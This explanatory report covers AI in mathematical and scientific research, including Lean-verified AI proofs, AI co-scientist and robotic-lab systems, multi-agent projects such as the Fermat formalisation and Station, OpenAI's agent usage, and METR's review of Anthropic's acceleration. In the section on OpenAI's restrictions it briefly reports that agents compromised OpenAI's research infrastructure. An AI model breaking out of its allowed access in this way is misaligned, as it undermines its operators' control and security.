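All three results have versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. A mathematician or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, which accepts the theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

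A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, starts by defining an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Lean accepts the last step only if the proof supplies the rule that allows it or includes a command for Lean to find one.

A person writing a proof would skip many of the steps that Lean requires. One textbook proof relies on n^k being smaller than 2^n, where n is the length of the input. This is true for long inputs, and a human author would not mention the short ones. But if k is 3, it is false for every length from 2 to 9, so the Lean proof has to deal with those lengths separately. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) uses this proof to explain why some seemingly simple results are hard to put into Lean. Claude's five-page paper on invariant subspaces comes with 3,753 lines of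 Lean. Translating proofs into Lean used to take teams of volunteers, but agents can now do much of it, including for long proofs written by people.

Checking a proof in Lean removes the need to trust its author. Lean would have rejected two flawed proofs from the past. In 2013, two specialists announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after someone found a gap a few days later. In 2019, a supposed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture also failed.

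Lean does not check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended, so a person has to compare the two. Anthropic's files list small differences between its paper and the Lean version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every term in the formal theorem back to its definition and confirmed that the theorem states the original problem. The auditors also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered version. Szeider found that the Lean theorem for OpenAI's refutation of ETH was correctly stated and strong enough to refute the hypothesis, though it gave a slightly weaker limit than the paper.

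A correct proof may also be very hard to understand. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, said that nobody could read the paper without AI help (quoted in Aaronson, 2026). If an automated team produced results like this in AI research, its human supervisors would struggle to judge which of them mattered.

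Automatic checking also makes it practical to use agents that fail very often. If an agent finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts, Lean can reject the other 999 without human effort. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself over a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a more modest result than he had asked for.

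### New ideas and new questions

The results refute the claim that AI cannot have deep new ideas. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the constructions that specialists had been trying. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof of a lower limit than by the answer. He had never expected proving any such limit to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

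The AI's proofs build on earlier work, as human mathematicians' proofs do. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and the invariant subspace proof on another AI's construction. Even if the AI only combined published ideas, specialists who knew the same papers had not found these proofs.

P versus NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he believes it needs new techniques that AI will not invent on its own. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect a solution from AI soon. Fortnow also admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years, so his doubts deserve less weight than if he had foreseen the recent results.

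The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose good questions, because people had posed all three problems years before. Aaronson and Ambainis started with a broad question about when quantum computers are useful and found a precise statement about polynomials that would answer it. Other researchers then built research programmes around that statement. PSI's system proved the statement after people had already identified it as worth proving.

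An AI may not need much skill in choosing problems if it has a long list of good ones and can fail at most of them. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given before the October release. Since it solved 372, it must have tried more than 3,700. A human mathematician can attempt only a small number of hard problems in a career, so a bad choice matters more. But the list of famous open problems is shrinking, and someone will have to decide which new ones are worth working on.

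Most questions in AI research have no equivalent of Lean, and without one, the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on promising approaches after a few small tests. The proofs show that such failures probably don't come only from a lack of creativity, and that AI can work on a hard problem for days when it can tell whether it has succeeded.

### AI systems that propose experiments

Laboratory science is the opposite case. An experiment can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but each one costs money, materials and time. Several AI systems now do much of the thinking around experiments, while people or robots do the physical work:

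| System | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist (Google, February 2025) | Proposed, criticised and ranked hypotheses | Set the goal, chose which suggestions to test and ran the experiments |
| Robin (FutureHouse, May 2025) | Proposed a treatment strategy, drugs and experiments, and analysed the results | Chose the disease and did the laboratory work |
| Kosmos (Edison Scientific, November 2025) | Read papers, analysed data and wrote a report with its evidence | Supplied the data and the goal, and checked the findings |
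| GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory (OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, February 2026) | Designed batches of experiments and used the results to plan the next batch | Set the goal, prepared materials and looked after the equipment |

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on Gemini 2.0. Some agents suggest hypotheses, others look for faults, and the surviving ideas compete in a tournament. In one test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion matched an answer that the group had spent years finding and had not yet published. However, the system could draw on the group's earlier papers.

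*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) reports a better test of the co-scientist, using three new targets the system proposed for treating liver scarring. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. This is a good success rate for drug research, but three targets is a very small sample, and most drugs that work in laboratory tissue later fail in patients.

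Robin took on a larger part of a project. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do this. After people had tested them on cells, Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and suggested more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, but the evidence for using it against macular degeneration comes only from cells in a dish. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that the system produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main part of their paper. It could also change direction after seeing a result, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

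Kosmos has the clearest figures for accuracy. It works for up to 12 hours at a time, and in an average run it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from its reports:

| Type of statement | Share that was accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about published research | 82.1% |
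| Interpretations that combined several findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation, which requires the most judgement. If errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on five statements will have all five right only about 32% of the time. A scientist would therefore want to check the whole chain of reasoning before spending months on an experiment. All three 2025 systems used models that are now well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what similar systems could do with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

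### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Better ideas are of limited use until they are tested. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that faster early stages of research have moved the bottleneck to later ones such as testing.

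Scientists who save seven hours in a 40-hour week do the same work in 33 hours. If they spent all the saved time on equally productive research, they would get about 1.2 times as much done, which is useful but far from replacing a team. The figures also rely on people's estimates of their own time, which can be too generous, and the growing backlogs may have causes other than AI.

Judgement matters more when a laboratory has a backlog of hypotheses to test than it does in mathematics, where an AI can fail thousands of times and still succeed. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and one in 20 is correct. If AI supplies 200 more hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory will still make about one discovery a year. If AI instead helps it pick hypotheses with a one-in-five chance of being correct, it will make about four. The co-scientist's tournament is meant to do this kind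 of sorting, but it relies on other agents' ratings of how convincing the ideas are, and a highly rated idea may still fail when tested.

### What robotic laboratories can take over

Robots could shorten the queue for laboratory experiments by running more of them. They are already good at repeating standard steps, such as moving measured amounts of liquid between plates, heating samples and taking readings overnight. In a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed recipes for making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the project ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%.

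This is close to a scored task, because the laboratory can measure the cost of the protein after every round. Robots saved time by running an average of 6,000 reactions at once in each round, but GPT-5 had to wait for the results before planning the next. The work involved a single test protein, and people still had to handle the materials and improve the procedures.

Interpreting the results can be harder than running the experiments. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the products from X-ray measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined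 the measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had worked, but in many cases the software had probably mistaken known compounds for new ones, and a chemist needed to check the data.

Robots are also much less useful when an experiment is new or irregular. A standard plate has wells in known positions, but a piece of tissue, a live animal or a homemade instrument does not fit a fixed routine. Someone has to invent the procedure, notice that a sample looks contaminated and repair the machine when a tube gets blocked. An AI model can give instructions for some of this work, but today a person usually carries them out.

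Some experiments would be slow even with perfect robots. If a drug takes twelve weeks to show an effect in mice and each study depends on the last, a laboratory can run only about four studies a year.

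## Can many agents working together replace a team?

Extra workers can divide up much of the work in a research project, but they cannot shorten a twelve-week experiment. A group of agents may also be able to do tasks that one agent does badly, such as keeping track of a long project or noticing mistakes.

### How developers organise agents

Many systems have a lead agent that keeps the overall plan, gives each subagent a narrow job and collects the results. In the five-person post-training project, one subagent could read earlier papers while another collected faulty programs, so the details of either job would not fill up the lead agent's context window. But the whole group depends on the lead agent's judgement.

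Other systems let agents work in parallel on a shared record, such as a codebase or a list of proved theorems, which preserves their work after any one agent's session ends. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000 and with no active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system.

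Developers also use agents as reviewers. A reviewer that sees only the finished draft has no earlier conclusion to stick to, so it may notice a gap that the agent that wrote it missed. The agents in the shadow evaluations had such reviewers, but mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims.

Adding agents uses more computing power and makes faults harder to trace. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026) summarises Anthropic's advice that businesses start with one agent and add others only for a demonstrated need. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and outputs. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

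### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, a job that Anthropic says people had expected to take years. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

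The first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the eventual solution, Prove2Me. This platform keeps a shared graph of theorem statements that shows which ones depend on which. If a theorem follows from two smaller results, one agent can prove that it follows from them while two others prove the smaller results. The agents don't need to read each other's proofs, as long as they agree on the exact statements.

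The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next and to find results they could reuse. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500, and generated about six billion tokens of output. That output would cost about $240,000 at $40 per million output tokens, the price given for Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. But earlier mathematicians had already worked out most of the approach. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two human projects. A mathematician with a five-year grant for the same work thinks we learn nothing about mathematics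 from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it does not detect when an agent is trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false statement because it had reasoned through one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement. Copies of one model can therefore catch each other's mistakes, at least when a calculation can settle the question.

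*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof using an early version of that model. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 gives a time of 30 hours. If this was the same run, and the first group had about 50 agents, then twenty times as many agents finished about nine times as fast. Some of the speedup probably came from the newer model.

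### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians wrote the roughly 15,000-page proof that the list of these groups is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version of the proof, which has 43.1 million lines.

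People were more involved than in the Fermat project. The agents started with a blueprint, and Huxiu reports that the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. If all of them had worked every day for 24 days, the total would be 744 person-days, compared with 650 for the five-person project, but many probably worked far less.

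The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. According to Huxiu, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem. So when the existing plan failed, the project drew on two people who had spent decades on the subject.

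FormaTheoria, a system built by a team led from Tsinghua University, has formalised four theorems that form part of the same classification. ScienceNet reports that the team found the system was 4.2 times as fast when it ran independent tasks in parallel. The system still made only one change at a time when a change could affect the whole proof, and it passed doubtful cases to people.

Formal proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents because an agent can assume a result that nobody has proved yet and keep working. Model training is harder to divide because researchers need the result of one training run to decide what to try next.

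### Station, a small research community

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests a group of agents on questions without an automatic score. Its environment, Station, normally has six agents: three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. No lead agent assigns work. Each agent chooses a direction, orders experiments from a coding assistant and exchanges messages with the others. Papers that an AI reviewer accepts go into a shared archive for other agents to build on. Agents retire after at most 150 of a run's 300 rounds, but successors can inherit their notes.

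Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from abandoning hard questions for easier ones:

- **Supervisor:** One agent stops doing research and holds the others to their plans. Each agent commits to a direction for at least 60 rounds, and the Supervisor rejects almost every request to change sooner. It may not suggest directions itself.
- **Meta Reflection:** Every 50 rounds, each agent reviews its own work as an outside expert would, for example by asking whether it has read too much into one experiment. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews, whichever model normally runs the agent.

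Three of the five tasks used the main question of an ICLR paper. Du and Chung hid the paper's findings from the agents, divided them into 10 to 12 parts, and counted how many parts the agents rediscovered and supported with evidence. They compared Station with AI Scientist-v2, which follows a fixed series of research stages, and Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates to subagents. Both had at least as much time for experiments as Station had on average.

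| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing AI form plans, and how do they guide it? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a small neural network remember and forget past inputs? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

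Station's agents followed a first finding with a deeper question more often than the other systems did. On the planning question, the other systems made poor early choices about what to look for inside the game-playing AI, which held back their later analyses. Station generated about twice as much text as Codex, but that does not explain its lead, because it had already reached 72.4% on the planning question after 100 rounds, when it had generated about as much text as Codex. The remaining 200 rounds added little on any of the three tasks, raising the average from 61.2% to 62.7%.

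When Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together, Station's score on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and agents stayed with a direction for an average of 55.5 rounds instead of 67. The effect of each mechanism on its own is unknown. The reduced score was still three times the best result from the other systems, so most of Station's advantage must come from something else, such as its mix of models, its archive or its lack of a central leader, but the experiment does not show which.

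The planning question has two weaknesses as a test. The first is that the paper behind it came out in April 2025, so some of the models may have seen it in training, although the other systems used the same models and did badly. The second is that Chung was one of the paper's authors. The grading was more reliable, since an author of the paper who did not know which system had written each report agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

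The other two tasks had no hidden paper. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, passes it to a second model, the student, that trains only on number sequences the first one generated. The agents studied students that learned through a small add-on to the model. Transfer failed when the add-on was relatively large, but they found that training it only in the model's early layers restored the trait, raising the student's preference for cats from 4.4% to 30.2%. Du and Chung confirmed the effect with four other animals and believe it is new. The agents also found that transfer peaked at a medium-sized add-on, as did human researchers in a paper published after the agents' training data ended. Later work showed that this pattern disappears with better training settings and enough data.

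On the last task, the agents looked for ways to stop models from misreading images. They found that halving the output of one component in each of a model's last two layers raised its score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. When Du and Chung tried this on 1,000 new examples, the same model's accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, though another model's rose by 12.7. The change did help, but the agents' small test greatly exaggerated how much it helped the model they had studied.

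### Whether copies have the same ideas

Shared blind spots can cancel much of the benefit of a larger group. If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors will get past all of them. Three copies of a model might also catch 80% each, but if none can detect a particular 10% of errors, about 10% will get past all three, even if their other misses are independent. Adding more copies will hardly reduce that number. Nor will it do much to supply ideas that the model never generates.

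Few studies measure how varied agents' ideas are. Some of the best evidence comes from *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026), a September case study at Nokia Bell Labs in which agents tried to improve a system that finds the right repair document for a telecom fault report. The best human-designed system ranked a correct document first for 38% of reports. It combined several models, as an earlier human system had, and also reordered its search results and generated extra training data.

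None of the eight attempts used any of these three techniques, even though three of the attempts had documentation describing them all. The agents nearly always adjusted the settings and training data of a single model. The attempts ran on models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor Composer 2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B), but this did not produce very different ideas. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, too, almost all the agents found the same useful methods.

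Min and colleagues found that every agent working alone outperformed every team. The best single agent reached 34.3% after 17 experiments, while the best team reached 26.5% after 132. Three groups of agents were given separate areas to explore, but the agents' discussions rarely led to anything beyond changing settings. However, the teams started from a smaller language model, so teamwork may not be why they did worse.

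Discussion can also make agents more alike. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, which summarises Anthropic's experiments from August, reports that agents tended to make similar decisions and were poor at checking one another's claims. In a shared archive like Station's, several later projects can build on an unchecked mistake. Lean protected the two large proofs from this.

### Who sets the direction

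The telecom agents needed people to do much more than choose the goal. Min and colleagues had to define the areas to search, because agents working on their own changed only standard settings. Agents stopped early despite instructions never to stop, so the researchers wrote a program to restart them. Some agents repeated old experiments or left much of the chips' memory unused. The three models were not the strongest available, and newer ones may need less supervision.

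The agents still beat an earlier human system that scored 25.1%, and the project took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the human-designed systems. The comparison is unfair because the agents started with data, code and a test that people had prepared. The task also had an automatic score, although Min and colleagues call it open-ended because so many designs were possible.

Station's agents chose their own directions, but often chose badly. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 out of 5. Most of these 18 concerned minor details that would reveal little about how the AI plans. A research leader who shared that opinion would have rejected them, but Station's Supervisor has instructions to approve most first proposals and then hold each agent to its proposal for at least 60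 rounds, a fifth of the run.

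## What organisations find when they use agents as research staff

In Station and the telecom project, researchers built a setting for the agents and studied what happened. Inside AI companies, agents work on whatever the staff need that day, alongside people who can step in. OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use agents, and METR has investigated whether agents make Anthropic's models improve faster. Epoch AI has tested whether agents do its office work well enough to replace an employee on a task.

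### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of the year, the median member used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median member was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that usage would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year respectively, although OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers to run its own models.

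Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the agents ran for 24.8 hours for each day a person worked. The total includes subagents and agents running at the same time.

Running time is a poor measure of research. Three invented cases show how far the two can differ:

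| What the agents do | Agent-workdays | What the team gains |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents spend two hours each on the same bug, and one fixes it | 1 | One fix |
| One agent watches a training run for eight hours | 1 | A few checks that a person would have made between other jobs |
| One agent takes 20 minutes to write code that would take a person a day | 0.04 | A day's coding |

The figure would fall if OpenAI introduced a model that did the same work in half the time, and rise if researchers set ten agents on every problem and kept only the best answer. It is also an average over people whose use of agents differs more than tenfold, so the typical researcher probably has well under three agent-workdays of help a day.

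OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI links this to the spread of Codex, but notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over the same period. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of discoveries, because people may test weaker ideas when testing becomes easier.

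Success rates come closer to measuring useful work because they are based on tasks that staff assigned. These rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July. However, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 60 of 100 sessions succeeded, 20 failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Vague tasks are probably harder to judge and harder to do, so the true rate would probably be nearer the bottom of that range.

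Planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output, and people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI does not separate small interventions that need no research judgement, such as telling an agent which folder to use, from large ones that need a lot, such as telling it that its comparison is meaningless. So nobody outside the company can tell how much of the judgement in these tasks came from people.

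### The Luna project

GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of Luna is one of the largest single jobs that OpenAI has credited to an agent. One employee estimated that it saved two researchers two weeks each. That would be 20 working days, or about 3% of the 650 working days in the five-person post-training project.

OpenAI's September post does not mention Luna, so its figures don't show how often people corrected Sol, how many training runs failed or how much computing power the job took. These details would show whether Sol carried out a small project alone, from the first prompt to the finished model, or whether researchers delegated the work and told it what to change after its first few attempts. It would also help to know how Luna compares with a version trained by people, because an agent can finish a training run and still produce a worse model than an expert would have.

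### When OpenAI restricted its agents

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service that gives models isolated places to run code during training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit them. Until 6 August, most of the chips assigned to reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

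On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to more restrictions on it. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been allocated about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

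Researchers were able to find other work for nearly all the chips within a week because they had other projects and models. A company that had handed a whole line of research to one model would have fewer ways to continue if it had to restrict that model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to much more information about Anthropic than OpenAI has published about itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz says Anthropic also gave them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice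 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, which would mean, for example, 19 points a year instead of 10.

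METR could place unreleased models on the timeline by the day most Anthropic employees got access, without waiting for a public release that might never come. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
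| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

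An example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose three models, released six months apart, solve 50%, 73% and 90% of a benchmark. Measured in percentage points, the gains are 23 and then 17, so progress slowed by about a quarter. But the last tasks on a benchmark are usually the hardest, and researchers often allow for this by using the logarithm of the odds of success, which stretches the scale near 100%. On that scale, the same results give gains of about 1.0 and 1.2, so progress sped up by about a fifth.

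According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for why the acceleration figure is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the 1.4 figure would understate its progress.

Most of METR's team thought the pace had doubled, and they relied on more than the benchmark scores. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

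### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration.

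Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In the interviews Brinsa describes, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong page that began in 2024, proposes that one of these things, the training method behind reasoning models, explains most of the change. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models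 did not speed up in 2024 but did so in a very similar way in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

This fits the public scores well, and also METR's lower figure for all developers, since the others would have accelerated earlier. METR agrees that AI was not the only cause in late 2025, so the disagreement is about 2026. A new training method should move a company to a faster but steady rate of progress, while help from agents should make the rate keep rising as the agents improve. The scores since October 2025 are too few and too noisy to distinguish a steady rate from a rising one. METR's reasons for favouring AI as the cause are mostly in evidence that Anthropic redacted.

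Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each of its engineers contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day as before, although it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, each researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and takes no more lines to do the same job. If agents used twice as many lines, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and output would only double.

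Staff give much higher estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The median in the March poll of research staff was about four times. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence, and the October and March polls asked different groups in different ways, which may explain part of the apparent tripling.

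Output measures do not depend on people's estimates of their own speed, but they lag. METR notes that an acceleration shows up in capability trends only after it has produced a better model. Researchers may have been working with better agents for months before a rise in benchmark scores is clear.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

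According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still examine how METR got from benchmark scores to 1.9, and argue about it as nostalgebraist does. But Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further acceleration over the next year, and readers have little evidence for this beyond METR's own statement.

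Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had agreed to a separate check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, but ended it before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR has some reasons to be gentle with Anthropic. It needs the company's permission for future investigations, and has said that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it is funded by donations. METR's conclusions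 were also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower progress while the investigation was under way.

### Whether the companies have reached their thresholds

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were getting too easy for its models. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in the private report.

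The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

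Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's February report, complaining that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

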